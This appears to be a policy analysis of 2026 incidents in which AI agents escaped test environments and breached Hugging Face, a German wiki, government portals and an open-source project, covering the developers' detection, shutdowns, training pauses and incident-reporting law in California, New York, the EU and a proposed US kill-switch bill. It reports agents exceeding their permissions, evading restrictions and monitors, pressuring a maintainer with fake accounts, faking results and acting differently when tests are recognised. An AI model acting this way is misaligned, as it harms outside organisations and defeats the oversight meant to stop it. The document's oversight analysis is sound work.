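Hugging Face's responders wanted AI to help them analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models they tried blocked the requests because the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, and ran it on their own machines. It let them do in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident. Developers could plan for this problem by arranging emergency access for victims, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the incident.

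### Shutting the models down

OpenAI acted quickly once it had connected the alert to its test. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI blocked the test from running.

Finding every version of the models took much longer. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. But on July 29 it shut down one more version, which staff had missed because it was getting little use.

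The full shutdown therefore took ten days from the alert, and ended six days after staff reported it complete. The last version may have been harmless, but a company can't stop a model if it doesn't know the model is running. An assessor could test for this by asking the company for a list of every running version of a model, then searching for any that aren't on it.

When OpenAI published its report, it was still developing tools to find and stop particular kinds of tests across the company. It introduced Control Room, its central halt system, in November.

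OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It also claims that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so an incident it hadn't seen before would be a fairer test.

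### Incidents that stayed hidden for longer

The Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, Anthropic found that several of its Claude models had hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April. A Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), says that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and that the intrusions happened in tests with an outside partner. Two of the victims hadn't noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

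Anthropic deserves credit for searching its old records and warning the victims. But it had missed the earliest intrusion for roughly three months, and discovered it only after another company's agents had made the news. Spot checks would probably have missed the intrusions too. If each happened in a single run, checking a random 1% of the runs would have given only about a 3% chance of finding any of the three.

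In another case, OpenAI agents posted messages on a German-language wiki in June while its administrator tried to contain them by manually deleting pages. One agent mentioned the clean-up on June 19, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Outside researchers later found the posts and linked them to OpenAI, partly through internet addresses associated with the company.

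TechRadar reported that OpenAI had kept the incident quiet for weeks because it resembled the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training, testing or use. The lack of a standard partly explains why the public had to wait, but it would be a poor reason to delay telling the administrator, who could have used the information straight away.

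Australian authorities learned of an incident after an even longer delay. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a government portal for Medicare statistics in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patient records.

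In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested agents with internet access and with their cyber safeguards turned off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person maintaining it. The institute says no harm resulted. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions that nobody had approved. OpenAI notes that the institute hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and that the institute identified this as a possible contributing cause.

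Clearer instructions might not have been enough. When the institute replayed the scenario with Claude, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also described the scenario as a test more often, so they might behave worse in situations that don't look like tests.

When a developer lends a model to a tester, the developer's contingency plan may depend on equipment and staff it doesn't control. Before the test starts, the two organisations need to agree on who watches the agents, who can stop them and who contacts anyone affected.

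### OpenAI's August pause

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, that roughly means a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

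OpenAI called the evidence preliminary and said that Astra "may" have crossed the threshold, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes the rating as settled. OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to work on Astra without waiting to be sure.

The pause had several parts:

- Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.
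- It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. So was a significant amount of work on Astra that OpenAI hadn't yet moved to more secure environments.

Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and work on customer products. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had reported on August 10 that OpenAI was pausing some of its work on Astra but still planned to release it.

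The two-week stop got the most attention, but outsiders can learn more about OpenAI's priorities from the other restrictions, which lasted longer. OpenAI delayed its largest run while it used smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. If the company had only wanted to look careful, it could have stopped something less important.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

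That rule is much better than the one OpenAI seems to have followed on June 27, because staff no longer need proof of danger before they stop a test. But it still allows up to an hour of activity after the monitors notice a problem, and it depends on the monitors understanding what a model is doing. For that, OpenAI relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which Forlini notes doesn't always reflect the model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

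Outsiders could check little of this at the time. OpenAI described the two-week stop in the past tense, without giving its dates, and hadn't yet published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Forlini concluded that without those details it was hard to tell whether the new safeguards were adequate.

### Anthropic's answer in August

Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That could have been reasonable if Anthropic had already fixed the problems that made OpenAI's pause necessary. For example, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring of models' reasoning hadn't covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. If Anthropic already monitored similar tests, it had less to fix.

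Anthropic's models hacked three organisations without the company noticing. Anthropic could fairly reply that pausing its own training wouldn't have prevented this, because it happened in tests with an outside partner. Still, the intrusions showed that Anthropic's safeguards didn't reliably cover everywhere its models were running.

Anthropic's position had changed by late September. Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, frozen the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. The change suggests that its August answer was too confident, though Anthropic may have learned something new in the meantime.

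### The September pause

On September 20, an OpenAI research model that was meant to work offline reached a public chatbot on the internet. It was trying to answer a research question during training. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have stopped the run, but it failed. The run continued for about two and a half more hours until someone stopped it manually.

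The table compares OpenAI's response with its response in July.

| | July intrusion | September 20 escape |
|---|---|---|
| From internet access to the alert that led to a halt | About 11 days | Within 15 minutes |
| From that alert to the halt | Up to about a day for the tests, ten days for the last version of the model | Over two and a half hours |
| From that alert to OpenAI's public disclosure | Two days | Five days |

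Detection improved a lot, though the two incidents weren't equally difficult. In September, detection took less than a tenth of the time the agent was active. Most of the rest passed after a person had acknowledged the alert, so the main problem was now stopping the run.

OpenAI's August announcement lets readers compare the response with a published rule. Reaching the internet from an offline environment seems to be a breach of a critical security boundary, which would put the alert in the most serious class. If so, staff should have paused the run within half an hour unless they could show it was a false alarm. They took about two hours longer than that. They may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, in which case the plan also needed someone to check that it had.

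OpenAI announced a wider pause on September 25, hours after saying it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI had been concerned enough to warn the agencies involved, though its agents didn't appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information.

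This pause was broader than August's. It covered training, testing and any use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. ChatGPT and the service other companies use to build on OpenAI's models continued as normal.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. OpenAI stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the others. Pausing when an assumption fails is how a safety case should work, but OpenAI announced the wider pause five days after the escape, so other runs that relied on the same assumption may have continued in the meantime.

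### Who judged the restart safe

OpenAI would end the September pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then doing more red-teaming of the system. It also decided to abandon the run that had escaped and start a new one with more training against such behaviour. The old run had already penalised escapes like this one, so resuming it after only repairing the network would have left OpenAI with a model that had learned to work around its limits or hadn't learned to respect them.

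OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on October 1, 11 days after the escape. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes its new approach, which includes offline environments, several layers of isolation and large-scale attacks on the barriers by its strongest models. These attacks exposed further weaknesses. They also led OpenAI to disclose a flaw in widely used software, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

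The red-teaming found problems, which is encouraging because a test that finds nothing may just be too easy. But this doesn't show that OpenAI's models found every problem. It would help to know how quickly they were finding new weaknesses when OpenAI decided to restart. If they were still finding one every day, more probably remained.

OpenAI itself decided that it had met its conditions for the restart, and no outside body had to agree. The board committee that oversees its safety practices is more independent than the researchers who wanted to resume their work, but it is still part of the organisation.

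Giving the company a large role makes sense because its engineers know the systems best and few outsiders could run attacks with models as capable as OpenAI's. But those engineers work for a company that loses time and money while training is stopped. The July 7 restart shows that even well-meaning staff can miss something important when they work closely on a problem.

An outside assessor could have checked the two published conditions before October 1 without taking over the whole decision. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring and published their findings on October 22, but they examined the system as it stood in July. Their work doesn't show whether OpenAI was ready to restart.

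OpenAI also waited until October 23, just over three weeks after training had resumed, to announce the restart. Any outside objection to its evidence would therefore have come after the restart. A company could instead publish its evidence a few days before restarting, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

OpenAI says it expects to pause again as AI develops. After the Hugging Face incident, it promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

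### A recall ordered by the government

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. This was the clearest example that year of a company withdrawing powerful models, but it was unrelated to an escape.

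This incident shows that a developer can withdraw models for 19 days when customers reach them through servers it controls. That precedent is useful in an emergency such as widespread misuse, when a company might otherwise argue that its customers couldn't manage without the model. The incident also shows that a government can sometimes force such a withdrawal.

Anthropic's recall provides very little evidence about whether a developer could stop a runaway agent. The models weren't resisting, and Anthropic didn't have to find out what they had done or where they were running. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had to find accounts the agents had created and versions of the model that its own staff had missed. A recall also wouldn't necessarily stop a developer from using the model internally.

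### How much an incident reveals

Incidents can expose failures that don't show up in a written plan. Outsiders could not have learned from any published policy that staff on call would let a suspicious test continue, or that an automatic shutdown would fail. Because the incidents weren't staged, they are among the best evidence outsiders have about how companies behave under pressure.

Outsiders see only the incidents that somebody detects and discloses. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a Chinese news summary from October, says that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The public has a detailed account of only a few of these cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR had separately documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against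 users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Neither number measures how often such incidents happen, since a company that searches harder will find more.

The known incidents also had mostly limited effects. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were looking for answers to a test. A model trying to keep control of the systems it had entered might have been much harder to remove, so OpenAI's eventual success is only weak evidence that it could remove such a model.

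First accounts can leave out a lot, even when a company is trying to be open. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had also accessed four accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points OpenAI published alongside it. OpenAI first disclosed the June 27 decision in its full report in late August.

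That report is unusually candid. Outside organizations, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped OpenAI investigate, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research publish their own findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Except where METR's report notes otherwise, OpenAI didn't redact anything important to their conclusions.

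The investigation's main limitation was its scope. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from July 7 to 13. That period included the agents' behaviour before and during the intrusion, but not the warnings in May and June, the July 5 response or any of the shutdown. Outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's account for those events.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, with access to the models and training data. To assess a contingency plan, they would also need to interview the people who responded. In this case, they could have asked the staff on call on June 27 what they knew, whether they thought they were allowed to stop the test, and whom they told when they decided not to.

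## What the law makes developers disclose and lets officials check

METR could investigate the Hugging Face intrusion only because OpenAI invited it to, and OpenAI chose the dates it would examine. A law can take some of those choices away from the company by requiring it to have a plan, letting the public read the plan, or letting an official test it. California's law requires a plan and lets the public read it. European Union law makes less information public but lets officials test much more.

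### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, implement and publish a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says the framework must outline the company's incident response, internal governance and protection for unreleased model weights. The company must review it every year.

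The law largely lets developers decide how to respond to an incident. It doesn't set severity levels, specify who must be able to stop a model, or limit how long a halt may take. OpenAI's short summary of its incident response plan may therefore comply even though it lacks these details. A company can also redact its framework to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

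Under California's SB 53, a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the law also prohibits developers from lying about catastrophic risks, how they manage them, or whether they comply with their framework. Outsiders can therefore put a little more trust in a statement made under SB 53 than in an ordinary blog post. However, a company can lower its legal risk by promising less in its framework.

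Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
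- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. So developers don't have to report the theft of a model's weights under the first heading if nobody has been hurt yet. This is odd because a warning would be most useful in the hours after a theft.

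The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists what the report must contain, including the date and nature of the incident. The report would alert officials, but a company could meet the requirement without explaining how long its staff took to notice the problem or stop the model.

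A less noticed duty in the California Legislature's *SB 53* covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and can do so confidentially. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models, so officials should be receiving information that outsiders need but don't have. But companies write these summaries themselves, and SB 53 gives the office no routine power to enter a company, question night-shift staff or order a trial shutdown.

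### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor first signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, the act will require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, as in California.

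The final version of New York's RAISE Act is closer to California's law than the original was. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York now identifies large developers by their revenue instead of the computing power they use. The most important remaining difference for emergencies is the reporting deadline, which is 15 days in California and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 72 hours in New York.

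An incident report in New York must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, the attorney general enforces the act and private individuals can't sue under it.

A 72-hour deadline is better for an emergency than a 15-day one, because officials may still be able to help. It also tests the company more, because a developer can't explain in that time why an event qualifies unless its staff already know the legal definition and someone is responsible for applying it, including at weekends.

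### The European Union's deadlines

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a large scale, which it calls systemic risk. Article 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires these companies to assess and reduce those risks, secure the model and the equipment it runs on, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Amendments in July 2026 left the main obligations for general-purpose models largely unchanged, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

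Companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply, and most of the relevant ones have signed it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns "undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the harm:

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
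| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

A company has longer to report a death than a hack, possibly because a hack or a power failure can spread while officials wait, and because it may take longer to establish whether a model contributed to a death. A company has to report a reasonably likely link even if it hasn't proved one.

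The first report has to cover the chain of events and what the company has done or plans to do in response. The company then updates officials at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report analyzes the root cause and any safeguard failures. These reports are much closer to what an assessor of a contingency plan would want than California's short report is.

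The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so it doesn't penalise slow detection. Suppose an agent breaks into another company on March 1, and its developer finds out on March 31. A report on April 5 would still be on time, even though the intrusion happened 35 days earlier. An official would need to compare the date of the incident with the date of discovery to see how long detection took.

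The public gets much less information. Signatories have to publish summaries of their framework and risk reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive material. Incident reports go to the Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities.

### What EU officials can do since August

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and fine a company for withholding them or sending misleading ones. If the documents aren't enough to judge whether the company complies, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Commission's panel of 60 independent experts.

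Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for every level of access that a company's employees have, including to the model weights and the machines that host the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while using it, and can make the company switch off logging that would show what officials were testing.

On paper, this is stronger than the access any company has given a private evaluator, because the company can't choose what officials examine or withdraw their access. Officials could use it to check parts of a contingency plan. For instance, with access to the hosting system, they could measure for themselves how long a halt takes.

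It is less clear whether officials could hold a full drill. Article 92 is about evaluating a model, and neither it nor the Commission's regulation mentions rehearsals. Before asking for access, the AI Office may talk with the company about its internal safeguards and procedures. In that discussion, officials could ask who can stop a model at night, but talking alone wouldn't test the answer.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to take measures to reduce the risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an urgent case, it can impose interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market, if it has preliminary grounds to think the company broke the law. A recall does little about a model that only the company's own staff use, so officials would need to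 rely on measures that reduce the risk inside the company.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California's penalty of $1 million per violation would total far less unless the state could prove a great many violations.

The Commission may find these powers harder to use than to obtain. Before they took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider whether they had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, and stricter than any the companies apply to their own evaluators, but it could exclude some of the people with the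 most relevant experience because many of them have worked with the companies.

### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The first test of these powers concerns the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

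On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) relays that these could open in December or slip to January (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both sets of intrusions happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that this exclusion appears in both the act's scope and its definition of a general-purpose model. Legal experts told reporters in October that they doubted the act covered these incidents.

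People familiar with the Commission's plans argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports this reading because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. So does Recital 115, part of the act's explanatory introduction, under which a company should report a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model". But a recital mainly helps to interpret a law, so a court may hesitate to let it override an explicit exemption.

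The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition fits an agent's escape onto the internet poorly, even though the escaped agent is operating in the real world.

The Commission has a better case if the company was already using the model for ordinary work. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. On one reading, the law therefore covers a powerful coding agent that staff use every day, even before any customer can buy it, but not the same model in a laboratory test.

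The Commission's position is also easier to defend if a tested model was a version of one already on sale, because the Code treats different versions of a model together, including those with few or no safeguards.

Under a broad exemption, the Commission would have the least power to examine how developers respond to problems in training and testing, where agents caused most of the trouble in 2026. Under a narrow one, companies might run fewer dangerous-capability tests if each test exposed them to a fine. The law could reduce that problem by exempting the test itself but regulating what happens once an agent affects someone outside it.

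### The proposed kill switch

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules requiring large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down.

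The department would also have to consider requiring a range of responses, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an older version. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a similar range in 2023. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident covered by the act.

After such an incident, the department could order a company to act. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other evidence. An appeal wouldn't suspend the order, and disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

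Checking that a shutdown really happened is a good idea, given that OpenAI overlooked a model version in July. But the bill would require that check only after an emergency order. It doesn't require regular drills, although the department could demand documents to find out whether a company runs any drills.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the more basic doubt that a capable model may resist being switched off. No statute can guarantee that a switch will work on such a model or reach a stolen copy, so developers shouldn't rely on a switch alone. They still need one because many failures will involve models that aren't resisting, and being unable to stop those is a worse problem than being unable to stop a model that resists.

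TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that shutting down a model would affect businesses that depend on it. The bill partly addresses this by directing the department to consider backups and the risk to critical infrastructure.

The bill's definitions may be a bigger weakness. The bill covers sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from a monitor and other losses of control even if nobody is hurt, which makes it broader than California's law. But it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face intrusion began in a structured test, so the incident that lawmakers cited in support of the bill might fall outside it. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion ends when the agent gets out, but it would be better for the bill to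 say so explicitly.

### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose a company's engineers use an unreleased model as a coding agent. The agent gets around the limits on its permissions and starts a project nobody asked for. A monitor alerts the engineer on duty, who stops the agent after 40 minutes. The agent hasn't hurt anyone or damaged anything.

In California, the company probably doesn't have to report this. Two of the four definitions of a reportable incident require an injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers deception, so if the agent hid its project from the monitor, the company has to decide whether this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law sets no threshold for a material increase, and the company makes the first judgement about its own model. Either way, it has to follow the response procedure in its published framework.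 It should also reconsider its assessment of internal risk, and officials would then learn of the event a few months later.

New York's deadline for a qualifying event would be three days instead of 15, but that would make no difference if the company concluded that the event didn't qualify.

In the EU, the first question is whether the AI Act applies. The engineers were using the agent for real work, so the company would find it harder to rely on the research exemption than if they had been testing it. Even if the act applies, the company probably has nothing to report, because this counts as a near miss under the Code: a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Companies have to include patterns of near misses when they report a related serious incident, but the Code's reporting deadlines don't apply to a near miss on its own.

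The answer changes if the agent broke into another organisation's system or accessed its own weights in secure storage. The Code lists both as cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days. But it also adopts the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules. A company could argue that a break-in with none of these effects doesn't qualify. The Commission probably disagrees, since the deadline for stolen weights would then have little purpose, but the text should be clearer.

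The table shows how small changes to the story affect the duty to report. The last column assumes that Congress passes the bill as introduced.

| What the agent did | California | EU Code | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded its permissions openly | Probably no report | Probably no report | Report if it pursued an unintended goal |
| Also hid this from the monitor | Report if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably no report | Report within 15 days |
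| Also broke into another organisation | The same test as above | First report within five days, if the breach is serious | Report within 15 days |
| Did all of this during a safety test | Depends on what the test was designed to bring out | Disputed | Probably no report |

The bill defines the companies it covers partly by the models they offer to others, so a company could argue that a model only its own staff use isn't covered.

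An outsider might never hear about any of these versions, though each would be good evidence about the company's plan. If a law requires reports only after serious harm, officials learn mainly about plans that failed and miss most of the cases where a plan worked or the company was lucky.

The four sets of rules compare as follows on the plan itself:

| | A plan must exist | The public can read it | An official can test it |
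|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, including incident response | Yes, with redactions | No routine power |
| New York, from 2027 | Yes, as a safety framework | Yes | The state receives reports, and the attorney general can sue |
| EU | A risk framework, and a process for reporting incidents | A summary, where necessary | Yes, for the model and its systems; drills are unclear |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if passed | The ability to shut down, and perhaps a range of responses | Not required | Yes, after an emergency order |

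### Whether incident reports should stay confidential

California exempts incident reports, internal risk summaries and employees' reports from its public records law. Officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security. The AI Kill Switch Act would similarly exempt non-public information that companies submit. The Commission must protect business secrets in its proceedings.

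Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be frank. A useful report describes the weakness that an agent exploited, and publishing it could expose other companies that may still have the same weakness. The company's lawyers would also have a strong reason to keep a public report short. US aviation offers some support for confidentiality. Pilots and controllers have sent confidential reports of near misses to a NASA programme since the 1970s, and many would presumably have kept quiet if their employers and the newspapers could read their names.

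Public reports could also make the companies that look hardest for incidents seem the least safe.

But if the reports are secret, the public has to trust the officials instead of the company. It can't tell whether the company filed a report on time, whether anyone with the right expertise read it, or whether the state acted on it. An understaffed office could receive an alarming report and do nothing. Outsiders also can't check whether the company's response matched its published plan.

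NASA deals with part of this by removing names and publishing what it learns. California will try something similar from 2027, when its Office of Emergency Services has to produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. Hiding identities will be harder than in aviation, which has thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so almost any detail could identify one, and officials may remove so much that the report is of little use.

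It would be better to keep the technical weakness secret and, after a fixed delay, publish the company's name and the dates when the incident began and when the company noticed it, stopped the model and told officials. Victims shouldn't have to wait for publication, since they may need to change their passwords right away.
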